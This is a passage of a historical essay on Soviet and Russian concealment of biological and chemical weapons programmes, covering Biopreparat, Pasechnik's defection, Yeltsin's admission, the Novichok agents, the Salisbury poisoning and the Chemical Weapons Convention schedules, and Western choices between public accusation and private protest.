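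The Politburo wanted the stockpile and the weapons-filling machinery destroyed within about 18 months. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, into 1990. In a CISSM summary he submitted to Congress in 2014, Leitenberg says destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. Production and advanced research continued throughout, and officials expected production to go on until mid-1991.

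Concealment was probably a large part of the motive for getting rid of the stockpile, since the prospect of inspectors had prompted the discussion. The mobilisation plants could have replaced the stockpile if war threatened, so getting rid of it could have helped the government pass an inspection without giving up the ability to rearm. Some of the officials involved may still have meant it as a step towards disarmament.

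### Pasechnik and the dispute of January 1990

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Urban (1993) writes in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, his report of Pasechnik's first interview, that Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Britain. According to other accounts, he approached the British embassy in Paris.

Pasechnik had accepted the directorship in 1975, at 38, but spent five years struggling to get staff, equipment and buildings. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, its scientists used harmless vaccine strains to work out what concentrations of germs in the air would do the most damage. They studied tularaemia, a debilitating and sometimes fatal disease, and from 1985 worked intensively on plague. Pasechnik told Urban that nobody explained the institute's purpose to him directly. He worked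 it out from top-secret documents, and said he learned only after defecting that the programme broke a treaty.

British officials debriefed him for several months and shared the results with Washington, while officials in Moscow prepared for questions. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes the Moscow officials' internal papers, from Katayev's collection. A draft note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, though the note also contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved.

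On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. It proposed exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States and telling Western governments that the Soviet side was investigating Sverdlovsk. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on 10 January, writing that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

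Two Central Committee officials complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them was Katayev, who three years earlier had written frankly that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. Yazov's argument helps explain why even modest openness was difficult. The government had denied for years that it had such weapons, and it could hardly share information about them without revealing that those denials were false.

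### The démarche and Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, told Shevardnadze's deputy Alexander Bessmertnykh that their governments had information about a large, secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg's slides date the démarche to 15 May, but 14 May fits better with the Soviet reply, since Hoffman dates a letter about it to 15 May.

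Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry, wrote the letter at Gorbachev's request and sent it to him and Shevardnadze. In three typed pages he conceded that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them", meaning twelve germ or toxin formulations and ways to deliver them. Gorbachev could not tell from that figure what the scientists had developed since he took power. Hoffman calls the letter's history of the programme very selective. According to Leitenberg's slides, the letter also contained disinformation and a claim that the United States was doing the same.

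On the same day, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, were among those who signed a joint note on the coming talks with US Secretary of State James Baker. The Politburo approved the negotiating directives on 16 May, according to the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990). On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing at Zagorsk, a monastery town where the Defence Ministry had one of its biological institutes. In the car, with only two interpreters present, Baker handed him a paper on the programme. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze "didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Zaikov's letter was already addressed to Shevardnadze by then, though he may not yet have read it.

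Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the formal reply to the démarche. Ken Alibek, who delivered it to the foreign ministry, remembered Karpov telling him that "none of what is written here is true".

Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. Officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the answer Shevardnadze was to give Baker at the start of August. In the translation in the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, Shevardnadze declares that no Soviet activity "at the present time" would breach the convention, then adds, "We have no biological weapons."

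The text also offered more access than Moscow had ever allowed. Americans could visit any biological facility named in their memorandum, and their scientists could come to work there before the end of the year. The Soviet side proposed joint research on defence against biological weapons and said it was considering a law to make breaches of the convention a crime. These offers could have come from an honest government trying to clear its name, or from one with something to hide that was betting its scientists could explain away whatever the visitors found.

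In his memoirs, Shevardnadze called the episode "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and added that lying was always unproductive.

### The visits of January 1991

After long negotiations over the terms, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, including Pasechnik's. Members of the team later described a chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, that seemed designed for testing explosive devices. The lights inside did not work, and the hosts objected when a visitor took out a torch. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on smallpox, which more senior staff then denied. The Soviet Union had told the World Health Organization that it kept the virus only in Moscow.

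None of this proved that the institutes were making weapons, and the hosts had an innocent explanation for each suspicious feature. But the visitors could compare the buildings with the description of the system given by Pasechnik, a defector, and they left more suspicious than they had arrived. Without his description, they might have noticed only that the laboratories were well equipped and the managers evasive.

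Soviet experts made a return visit to American sites in December 1991. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that the Soviet authorities afterwards accused the United States of continuing offensive work. Alibek, who travelled with the delegation, wrote in his memoir that he saw no sign of such a programme. The visit convinced him that KGB officers had been wrong to tell Soviet scientists for years that the United States had one.

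### Did Gorbachev lie?

American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev first said that he did not know about it but would find out. Later he said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and added that he had heard the Americans did. He may have known the truth and lied, his subordinates may have misinformed him, or he may have known but been too weak to make the military stop.

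Zaikov's letter is the strongest evidence that Gorbachev lied. Whatever it left out, it told him that the Soviet armed forces had developed biological weapons after the country joined a treaty banning them, and he had it more than two weeks before Camp David. What he knew before the letter is less certain. Hoffman considers his role unclear up to that date. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal programme, and names him as one of only four people who knew everything, with Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov. The Politburo is unlikely to have set a timetable for destroying the stockpile without its general secretary understanding what the stockpile was. But the papers that describe these discussions do not establish how much he knew about the research that was to continue.

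Gorbachev's subordinates certainly misled him. Leitenberg himself says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo and that the KGB controlled the information he received, which makes it hard to believe that he knew everything. If the ministry told him that the stocks were disappearing and the remaining research was defensive, he could have believed that the problem was nearly over. The claim that the Americans had a programme too would have made the problem look less serious.

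However, misinformation cannot explain a flat denial by Gorbachev after Zaikov had conceded so much. Foreign leaders kept bringing Gorbachev specific allegations that contradicted his own officials, and nothing in the published papers suggests that he ordered anyone outside the programme to investigate. A leader who wanted better information could get it, as Boris Yeltsin did in late 1991 when he obtained a good report on the programme from one of his deputies.

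The argument that Gorbachev was too weak to act depends heavily on the date. By late 1990 he faced food shortages and independence movements in several republics, and he had turned to the hard-liners for support. Shevardnadze resigned in protest that December, warning of a coming dictatorship. A public fight with the army and the KGB over their most secret programme could have endangered Gorbachev's position, and some of the men he would have had to confront tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

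Gorbachev had been much stronger two years earlier and could overrule the generals. In December 1988 he announced large unilateral troop cuts at the United Nations, although some military and KGB leaders did not know their full scale in advance. When the Politburo discussed the cuts later that month, Yazov reported that "everyone reacted with understanding" (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2014, in *The Shevardnadze File*). At the same meeting Gorbachev opposed publishing the size of the reductions, because people would then learn how large Soviet military spending was and the speech would lose some of its effect.

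Gorbachev probably knew from 1986 that the Soviet Union possessed banned weapons, but not the scale of the research behind them. He had the power to end the whole programme, but he accepted a plan that dealt only with the parts an inspector might find. By the time foreign governments confronted him, shutting it down would have been dangerous. This makes his inaction easier to understand, but he was still lying when he denied the programme after May 1990.

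### Yeltsin's admission

At the end of 1991, the United States gave the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum on the Soviet biological weapons programme. Over the following months, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. He privately told the British and American governments that Soviet officials had lied to them.

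On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin issued a decree that ended research on offensive biological weapons. According to a State Department briefing published by FAS, it also ordered the closure of test facilities and the dismantling of "experimental technological lines" for producing biological agents. The word "experimental" played down factories that could have made agents by the tonne.

That year Russia also had to complete Form F, a new form on which members of the convention declare their past offensive and defensive programmes. Urban reports that Russia confirmed in its declaration that it had done offensive research in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, where Vector was based, and asserted that all of it had stopped on the day of the decree. Conference notes in the Meselson Archive (2025) record a speaker who treated the form as Russia's admission of the violation. He said that the political leadership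 had prevailed over "some more narrow interests", and asked for careful clarification instead of emotional responses. Leitenberg calls the form a débâcle and says that Russia has never given the full account that the convention's members had agreed to provide. Russia conceded the violation in the form but gave other governments too little information to check that the work had ended.

On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the acting US secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to Kozyrev. In the copy that Urban obtained, they said they were very concerned that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". One project, they wrote, would allow industrial production of a plague strain resistant to heat, cold and 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik said that experiments on antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by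 the time he left in 1989, so the allegation implied that the work had advanced in the years since. The allegation may have come from a second defector from his institute, whom Leitenberg mentions. By assuming that Yeltsin did not know, the two ministers gave him a chance to act without admitting that he had broken his word.

### The trilateral process

British, American and Russian officials met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September and issued a joint statement. According to the text published by FAS, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and said it had cut staff in its military biological programmes by half and research funding for them by 30 per cent. These figures suggest that much of the military biological establishment was still in place, though what remained could lawfully have been working on defence.

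The three governments agreed to open non-military sites to visits. They left working groups to arrange visits to military sites "on a reciprocal basis", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording (FAS copy of the briefing). An American official told reporters that Russia had to deal with the legacy of a "20-year Soviet violation", while the United States had fully complied (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The agreement's wording still treated the two countries' military laboratories alike.

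A British minister told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia, in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard 1994). Leitenberg says the visits confirmed what London and Washington already believed. A working group of officials met only twice, in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September, and discussed "rules of the road" for visits to military laboratories (Hansard 1994), but those visits never took place.

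Russian negotiators insisted on settling every procedure and definition first, arguing that the lack of such rules had led earlier visitors to make false accusations. They also demanded access to medical research units that the US Army and Navy ran overseas. According to Leitenberg, by 1994 the Defence Ministry and the old military-industrial officials were reversing whatever the Russian foreign ministry conceded in the talks. The talks ended in 1996.

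In *The Elephant in the Room*, Christopher Davis (2014), a British intelligence officer who had helped to debrief Pasechnik, traces the failure to a concession at the first meeting with Soviet negotiators, in London in 1990. He writes that the Soviet side persuaded the State Department to accept reciprocity, and that Britain and the United States went along to seem open and reasonable. Neither country had biological weapons, so Russian inspectors had nothing comparable to find. Russian officials could instead ask for access to commercial and military sites that they knew the Americans would refuse to open, and then accuse them of hiding something.

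There were also good reasons for making the visits reciprocal. Many Soviet scientists sincerely believed that the Americans had kept their biological weapons programme, and only a visit could convince them otherwise, as it had convinced Alibek. Any Russian government would also have found it hard to admit foreigners to its military laboratories if its own experts could not make similar visits abroad. The mistake was to make access to the suspect sites depend on agreement about every other site, because this let the side under suspicion stop the process by asking for too much.

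Russia gave access more readily where it wanted foreign money. American and European programmes paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, and the donors satisfied themselves that these sites were now doing legitimate research. The Defence Ministry's three main institutes stayed closed to outsiders.

### Why the old officials stayed

On 28 February 1992 Yeltsin set up a commission to oversee biological and chemical disarmament and put General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a veteran of the chemical weapons programme, in charge. General Valentin Yevstigneev remained in charge of the military's biological work, and Yuri Kalinin remained head of Biopreparat. Both men had advised Yeltsin to continue the weapons programme. Yeltsin promised Western leaders that he would soon dismiss these men. Leitenberg says he never did, though Kuntsevich lost his position in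 1994.

Secrecy was one reason to keep the people who ran the system. Only a few people knew where its parts were and what they did, and a new government that wanted to dismantle it needed their help. Replacing them would have required someone else with access to the files. According to meeting notes in the National Library of Medicine, Yeltsin's adviser Alexei Yablokov believed that nobody could see the top-secret documents without a special presidential order. Yablokov had received one to investigate the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, so Yeltsin could issue such orders when he chose.

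Yeltsin also needed the army, above all in October 1993, when he used troops to defeat a rebellion by his parliament. American compliance reports up to 1995 portrayed him as willing to comply but obstructed, and Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies. The Russian diplomat Gregory Berdennikov told Urban much the same about Biopreparat: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

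Leitenberg judges Yeltsin more harshly. He thinks that Yeltsin was either never serious or incompetent, and cites the American ambassador James Goodby, who said that Yeltsin did not run his own government. By 1996 Yeltsin was telling President Clinton to stop bothering him about the subject. Yeltsin's failure to dismiss the officials as promised supports Leitenberg's view, since a president could control appointments even if he could not control what was in a laboratory. Admitting the violation had done Yeltsin little harm, because he could blame the Soviet leaders before him. To make sure that the work had ended, he would have had to confront generals whose support he needed.

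### Russia and the convention today

Russia no longer stands by Yeltsin's admission. Zilinskas describes how senior officials returned to the claim that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive after Vladimir Putin became president. The government also says it has no biological weapons now. Since 2021, the US State Department's compliance reports have assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the convention, a stronger finding than in earlier years. The published versions include little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot weigh it properly.

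Leitenberg and Zilinskas both cite a 2012 public statement in which Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. That one word, in a list that also included "wave" and "psychophysical" weapons, is weak evidence of a programme. The closed military institutes are a better reason for suspicion, though the fact that they are closed does not show what happens inside them.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin jointly called for a legally binding protocol to strengthen it (The American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention on the Prohibition*, 1998), two years after their own governments' visits had broken down. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American ambassador's argument that the traditional approach to verification was "not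 a workable structure for biological weapons". The Russian visits partly support both sides of that dispute. Visitors with good inside information learned a great deal at Biopreparat, but they could not enter sites that the Defence Ministry wanted to keep closed.

Members of the convention set up a new working group in 2022. At its session in December 2025, draft reports recommended another group, on compliance and verification. Members also planned four meetings for 2026.

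In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". More than two months later, the administration had taken no further public steps, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

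Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that, without new treaty rights, an AI system could compare states' annual declarations with their budgets, purchases, patents and scientific publications. It could flag oddities for human analysts, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, and the states concerned could then answer questions through the convention's existing consultations. But according to a 2025 report by the convention's support unit, 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations restricted access to them. A system limited to public data would therefore examine the more open states most closely. It would also have trouble detecting a programme like Biopreparat, whose institutes did enough real civilian research to fill a plausible declaration.

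## Novichok agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention talks

In May 1971 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to create a new generation of nerve agents. The decision was lawful because no treaty yet banned making or storing chemical weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war. In *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program*, Leitenberg contrasts Foliant with the biological weapons programme, which Soviet leaders were expanding at about the same time. The biological programme became illegal in 1975, while Foliant remained legal into the 1990s.

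Nerve agents disrupt control of the muscles and breathing, and very small amounts can kill. The Soviet military wanted agents that were more toxic, more stable and easier to produce than those it had. Chemists at GosNIIOKhT, a state research institute in Moscow with a branch at Shikhany on the Volga, made hundreds of compounds, but only a few proved useful. People now call them Novichok agents, from the Russian for "newcomer". According to Leitenberg, the armed forces accepted one for use, but the government never built the full-scale factory it had planned in Kazakhstan. Proekt's *The Secret Folio* (2018), a Russian journalistic investigation, reports estimates of total output ranging from 200 kilograms to 10 tonnes.

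In 1987 a leak at the Moscow institute poisoned a chemist, Andrei Zheleznyakov. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article Waller wrote in about December 1993, says KGB officers hid the cause by telling his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage, and had them sign a confidentiality pledge. The authorities had also blamed bad meat for the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

### Banned by purpose, checked by list

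The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and defines them to include any toxic chemical, unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in amounts that fit that purpose. The ban therefore also covers chemicals invented after the negotiators wrote it.

Inspectors cannot check every chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider peaceful uses. Members must declare the sites that handle listed chemicals and admit inspectors to them. Under the convention, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a new nerve agent that is missing from them is still illegal as a weapon, but a laboratory that makes it is not subject to the Schedule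 1 checks.

Soviet planners may have intended to exploit this gap. In March 1983 a secret decree ordered GosNIIOKhT to develop binary versions of the new agents, weapons that carry two less dangerous ingredients and combine them on the way to the target. The stated reason was to catch up with the United States, which was developing three such weapons. According to Leitenberg, the planners also wanted ingredients that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals, to get around the checks in a future treaty.

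This claim is plausible for the ingredients, since the superpowers had held several years of talks on a chemical weapons ban by 1983. But Leitenberg does not quote the decree, and an army might prefer ordinary ingredients because they are cheap and easy to obtain. The claim is much weaker for the agents themselves. Soviet chemists made the first ones in 1972, almost twenty years before negotiators settled the lists, and any new agent will be missing from a list of known ones, whatever its designers intended. Vladimir Uglev, one of the inventors, told Proekt that the binary project failed anyway.

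Russian officials later used the gap. *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an essay on the arms control blog The Trench, recounts several occasions since 1994 when Russian ambassadors and other senior officials argued that the lists took precedence over the general ban.

### What Moscow declared, 1987-1997

On 10 April 1987 Gorbachev announced in Prague that the Soviet Union "has terminated the production of chemical weapons". He added that it had none outside its borders and was building a plant to destroy its stocks. He did not mention the new agents, although the year before his government had built a site at Nukus, in Uzbekistan, to make them on a small scale and test them. No treaty required him to disclose anything. The announcement was accurate only if "production" meant full-scale manufacture for the stockpile.

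That October, 110 experts from 45 countries and 55 journalists visited Shikhany. According to NTI's *Russia Chemical Overview*, Soviet officials wanted to show that they had "nothing to hide". They displayed grenades, rockets, artillery shells and a Scud missile warhead, but none of the Novichok agents. They had no legal duty to show anything. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, who later ran Yeltsin's disarmament commission, told reporters that his side had held back some "modernised types" of standard weapons. He also stressed that the Soviet Union had no weapons that other countries lacked. This claim was seriously misleading, and one could defend it only by arguing that an agent still under development was not yet a weapon.

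The two governments made their first written commitments on 23 September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, during the meeting at which Shevardnadze told Baker the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar. In the Wyoming memorandum they agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons in two phases. The first phase covered the size of the stockpiles, the types of chemical in them, and where each side stored, produced or destroyed them. Neither side had to disclose its development sites until the second phase, when each had to give the "precise location, nature and general scope of activities" of any site it had used since 1946 to develop chemical weapons, including laboratories and test sites. Moscow could therefore leave the Foliant laboratories out of the first exchange without breaking the memorandum.

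The second phase began only in January 1994, after the Russian press had exposed the programme. FAS's *Chemical Weapons* describes the Russian data as incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent with earlier declarations. Russian officials admitted to the Americans that they had researched the new agents, but said they had to declare only stockpiled weapons, not small amounts made for development and testing. That might excuse leaving out the chemicals, but not the laboratories and test sites, which the memorandum mentioned explicitly. This was the clearest breach of a written commitment before the CWC, though neither government had ratified the memorandum.

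In a second agreement, signed on 1 June 1990, the two sides promised to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, but not to stop developing new ones. Test batches of Novichok would have broken the agreement only if they counted as production, and the agreement never came into force. Still, the work plainly contradicted its spirit. Ten months after signing it, Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to Kuntsevich, to another general and to the director of GosNIIOKhT for developing the agents and making them on a pilot scale. The award suggests that Gorbachev knew of the programme, but he may not have known its true state. According to Uglev, Kuntsevich admitted in 1995 that the winners had deceived the leadership by claiming to have a working binary weapon.

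Russia signed the CWC in January 1993, which obliged it not to act against the treaty's purpose. Its full obligations began when it became a member in late 1997. It declared about 40,000 tonnes of older agents and 24 production facilities, but never told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, about Novichok. Members must declare any chemical weapons they possess, whether or not the treaty lists them, and any laboratory they have used primarily to develop such weapons since 1946. If Russia still had Novichok weapons, or left out the laboratories that had developed them, it was violating the treaty. In 2011 the US government still could not tell whether Russia had declared all its stocks and development sites.

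### Mirzayanov and Fedorov go to the press

The chemist Vil Mirzayanov had worked in the programme for more than 25 years, and his job at GosNIIOKhT included checking what its tests released into the air. He first wrote about the new agents in a newspaper in October 1991. On 16 September 1992 he and Lev Fedorov, a scientist and environmental activist, published a fuller article in *Moscow News*. They reported that the institute had created a poison more powerful than any known nerve agent and that the work was continuing. Mirzayanov disclosed the name Novichok in an interview with the *Baltimore Sun*. He later told investigators that the secrecy damaged Russia and served only the "narrow interests" of those who ran the military chemical industry.

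The Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's domestic work, arrested him that autumn. He spent 11 days in Lefortovo prison before reform-minded members of parliament secured his release to house arrest. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime. The following month security officers questioned the *Baltimore Sun*'s Moscow correspondent, Will Englund, for three hours, and demanded notes and tapes from two Russian publications.

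Other witnesses spoke out despite the pressure. Zheleznyakov told his story to the press in late 1992 and died the following July. Uglev, whose seat on a local council gave him some immunity, confirmed Mirzayanov's account in early 1993. The US government protested Mirzayanov's arrest, and the Russian authorities dropped the case in 1994.

### Russia's denial

In March 2018, after the attack in Salisbury, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW said that no programme under the group name "novichok" had ever existed in the Russian Federation. The denial was narrow because the programme was officially called Foliant and had begun in the Soviet Union.

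A month later, the Russian Federation's *Aide Memoire on Enhancement of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) went further and suggested that the United States had planted part of the story. According to the paper, Mirzayanov had been only a technical assistant, and the US Army's chemical centre at Edgewood had supplied the formula he published in a 2008 book. It cited as evidence a 1998 American reference database that contained Edgewood's measurements of the compound inspectors found in Salisbury.

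If the paper describes the database correctly, American military chemists had studied the compound by 1998. That does not show that they invented it or passed it to Mirzayanov, who had published his first articles more than six years earlier. Russian officials had also acknowledged the research to the Americans in 1994.

The prosecution is even harder to reconcile with a planted story. Proekt obtained a letter of April 1993 in which Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, complained that Mirzayanov had harmed the country's defences by disclosing the results of its chemical weapons research. Kolesnikov would be unlikely to treat an American invention as a Russian state secret. He added that Mirzayanov had given details that Russia would not provide to other countries in its future declarations, which suggests that the military already expected to leave them out. The letter's authenticity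 rests on Proekt's reporting, but its contents fit the accounts of Uglev and Zheleznyakov.

The Russian paper argues more convincingly that finding a Novichok agent in Salisbury did not by itself prove who had used it, because a well-equipped laboratory in another country could have made the agents once the formulas were published.

### Why Western governments kept quiet

Western governments did not ask to add Novichok agents to the CWC's lists in 1992, and accounts of their reasons differ. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) write in *Updating the CWC* that these governments knew of the agents but feared that listing them would expose intelligence sources and tell other countries about a new kind of weapon. Leitenberg thinks the news came too late. Negotiators had agreed the lists by the end of 1991 and the whole text by September 1992, and he dates the first information on the agents to October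 1992. Nobody wanted to reopen the talks, and he says delegates never discussed it. The Russian paper similarly says states stayed silent to avoid delaying the treaty.

The late stage of the talks may explain why governments said nothing about the agents in 1992, but not why they stayed silent once the convention was in force and members could propose changes to the lists. Fear of spreading the knowledge better explains the later silence. It was a serious reason, because listing a chemical means identifying it publicly, which also tells would-be users what to make. That reason became much weaker when Mirzayanov published the structures in 2008. In 2011 the OPCW's scientific advisers noted claims about the agents but said that very little information was public. No government proposed listing them until 2018.

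During that time Russia could say it had nothing to declare, and the inspection system was slow to prepare for the agents. In 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz were still urging the OPCW to update its database of chemicals, train inspectors to test for Novichok and prepare its laboratories to identify it.

Leaving the agents off the CWC's lists also did harm inside Russia. In 1995 someone murdered the Moscow banker Ivan Kivelidi with a nerve agent that Mirzayanov and Uglev both later took to be Novichok. A security service officer testified that his superiors thought the chemist suspected of making the poison could not be prosecuted for it, because the substance was too new to be on Russia's own official list of poisons. A CWC listing would have given Russian lawmakers good reason to add the agents to that list.

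### Salisbury and the new listing

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, in southern England. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of treason in Russia, had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange in 2010. Both survived. That June, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a discarded perfume bottle that turned out to contain the nerve agent used on the Skripals, and she died on 8 July. Britain blamed Russia, and 28 countries expelled a total of 153 Russian diplomats, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025).

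After the attack, there was little reason left to stay silent. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia's own proposal, made in November, covered fewer compounds from those families but added another Novichok agent, as well as a class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. It also included a fifth group of chemicals, whose place on the list was disputed. Russia asked for these controls on Novichok compounds while denying that it had developed them.

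Russia blocked the Western proposal in April 2019 and offered to merge it with its own, which the Western sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed fifth group from its proposal, and in November the members approved both proposals by consensus. The change, the first ever made to the lists, took effect on 7 June 2020. It left out one family of agents that Mirzayanov had described, though the general ban still covers them. Members also do not have to declare sites they had dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the Shikhany institute. It gave the destruction of its declared stockpile as the reason, but demolishing the site before June 2020 would also have spared it from declaring the site under the new listing.

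### The official findings

The British government said in April 2018 that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichok within the past decade. If so, Russia had broken the CWC's central ban as well as its rules on declarations.

A public inquiry into Sturgess's death reported in December 2025. Hughes (2025), in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, explains that he generally treated a fact as proved if it was more likely than not. He also drew on secret evidence that outsiders cannot check, and an inquiry cannot convict anyone. He found that the agent came from Russia and that the two poisonings most likely involved the same batch (Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). He also found that three Russian military intelligence officers had carried out the attack on instructions, and that President Putin had authorised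 it (Jersey Evening Post's *Novichok victims family call for change as they criticise inquiry report* (2025)).

On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two Russian research institutes over Novichok and another poison, epibatidine, which it says killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. It had sanctioned GosNIIOKhT, Mirzayanov's former institute, in 2020 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*). Epibatidine is not on the CWC's lists either, so Britain's charge that Russia violated the convention by using it relies on the general ban.

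## Public accusation or private protest: Western choices

In the article "After Detection—What?" (January 1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that finding a violation achieves nothing unless the injured government is able and willing to respond. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had listed the consequences a violator might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

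Iklé thought most responses to a detected violation were weak, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. The public forgets quickly. Sanctions might stop a cautious violator but not a reckless one, and the injured government may not want to risk more promising policies to punish something already done. Restoring the military balance leaves the violator no worse off than before, so he loses nothing by trying. Iklé concluded that only a visible readiness to go beyond restoring the balance, by spending more on defence and accepting a faster arms race, would deter cheating.

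Biological weapons made the problem harder because, as Roberts points out, the United States would not respond to a violation by rebuilding the germ arsenal it had given up in 1969. It could improve its defences, hold back other agreements or protest.

### What a government weighs

A government that publicly accuses another has to show some evidence, which may expose an agent or a method of interception. Satellite photographs of a radar revealed little about intelligence methods, because Moscow already knew about the satellites. An accusation can also spoil negotiations on something more valuable, or weaken a foreign leader the accuser wants to keep in office. Western governments also worried that others would learn from publicity about Novichok how to make the nerve agents.

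Domestic politics can favor either public accusation or private protest. Roberts describes an American debate in which one extreme saw every violation as proof that arms control was a delusion, while the other ignored allegations because it thought opponents of arms control had made them in bad faith. An administration that made a charge public could expect the first group to use it against every treaty and the second to doubt it.

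The accuser may also be wrong, and a public charge is embarrassing to withdraw, whereas a mistaken private question does little harm. But a private protest is easier to ignore because no legislature, ally or newspaper is waiting for the answer.

### Sverdlovsk: a private question made public

Washington had to decide quickly what to do about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, because the first conference to review the Biological Weapons Convention was due to end in Geneva on 21 March 1980. That month the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed an accident at the city's military laboratory. It argued that the amount released was more than peaceful work would need, and found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks had been involved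 but dissented on current production, for which it saw too little evidence.

The committee was right about the accident, but its argument from the quantity of spores was weak. Meselson's team later estimated that less than a gram had escaped.

On 17 March the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Watson, raised the outbreak privately with Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister. The next day a State Department spokesman told reporters that people in Sverdlovsk might have been accidentally exposed to a biological warfare agent. According to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, the department asked Moscow for more information and expressed concern at the Geneva conference.

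The Soviet Union replied on 20 March. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), Viktor Komplektov of the foreign ministry repeated the official story of contaminated meat and said that the outbreak had nothing to do with the convention. He accused Washington of using a pretext to cast doubt on the treaty while its members were meeting. The American diplomat answered that the question had to be raised before the members went home. At the door, Komplektov complained that everything Watson had said to Korniyenko had appeared in the press within 24 hours, as happened "every time".

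He had a point, since the Americans had barely tried raising the matter privately. But the authorities in Sverdlovsk had been blaming contaminated meat for almost a year, and Moscow would probably have given the same answer to a private inquiry. On 24 March TASS published its own reply, titled "A Germ of Lying", according to the National Security Archive.

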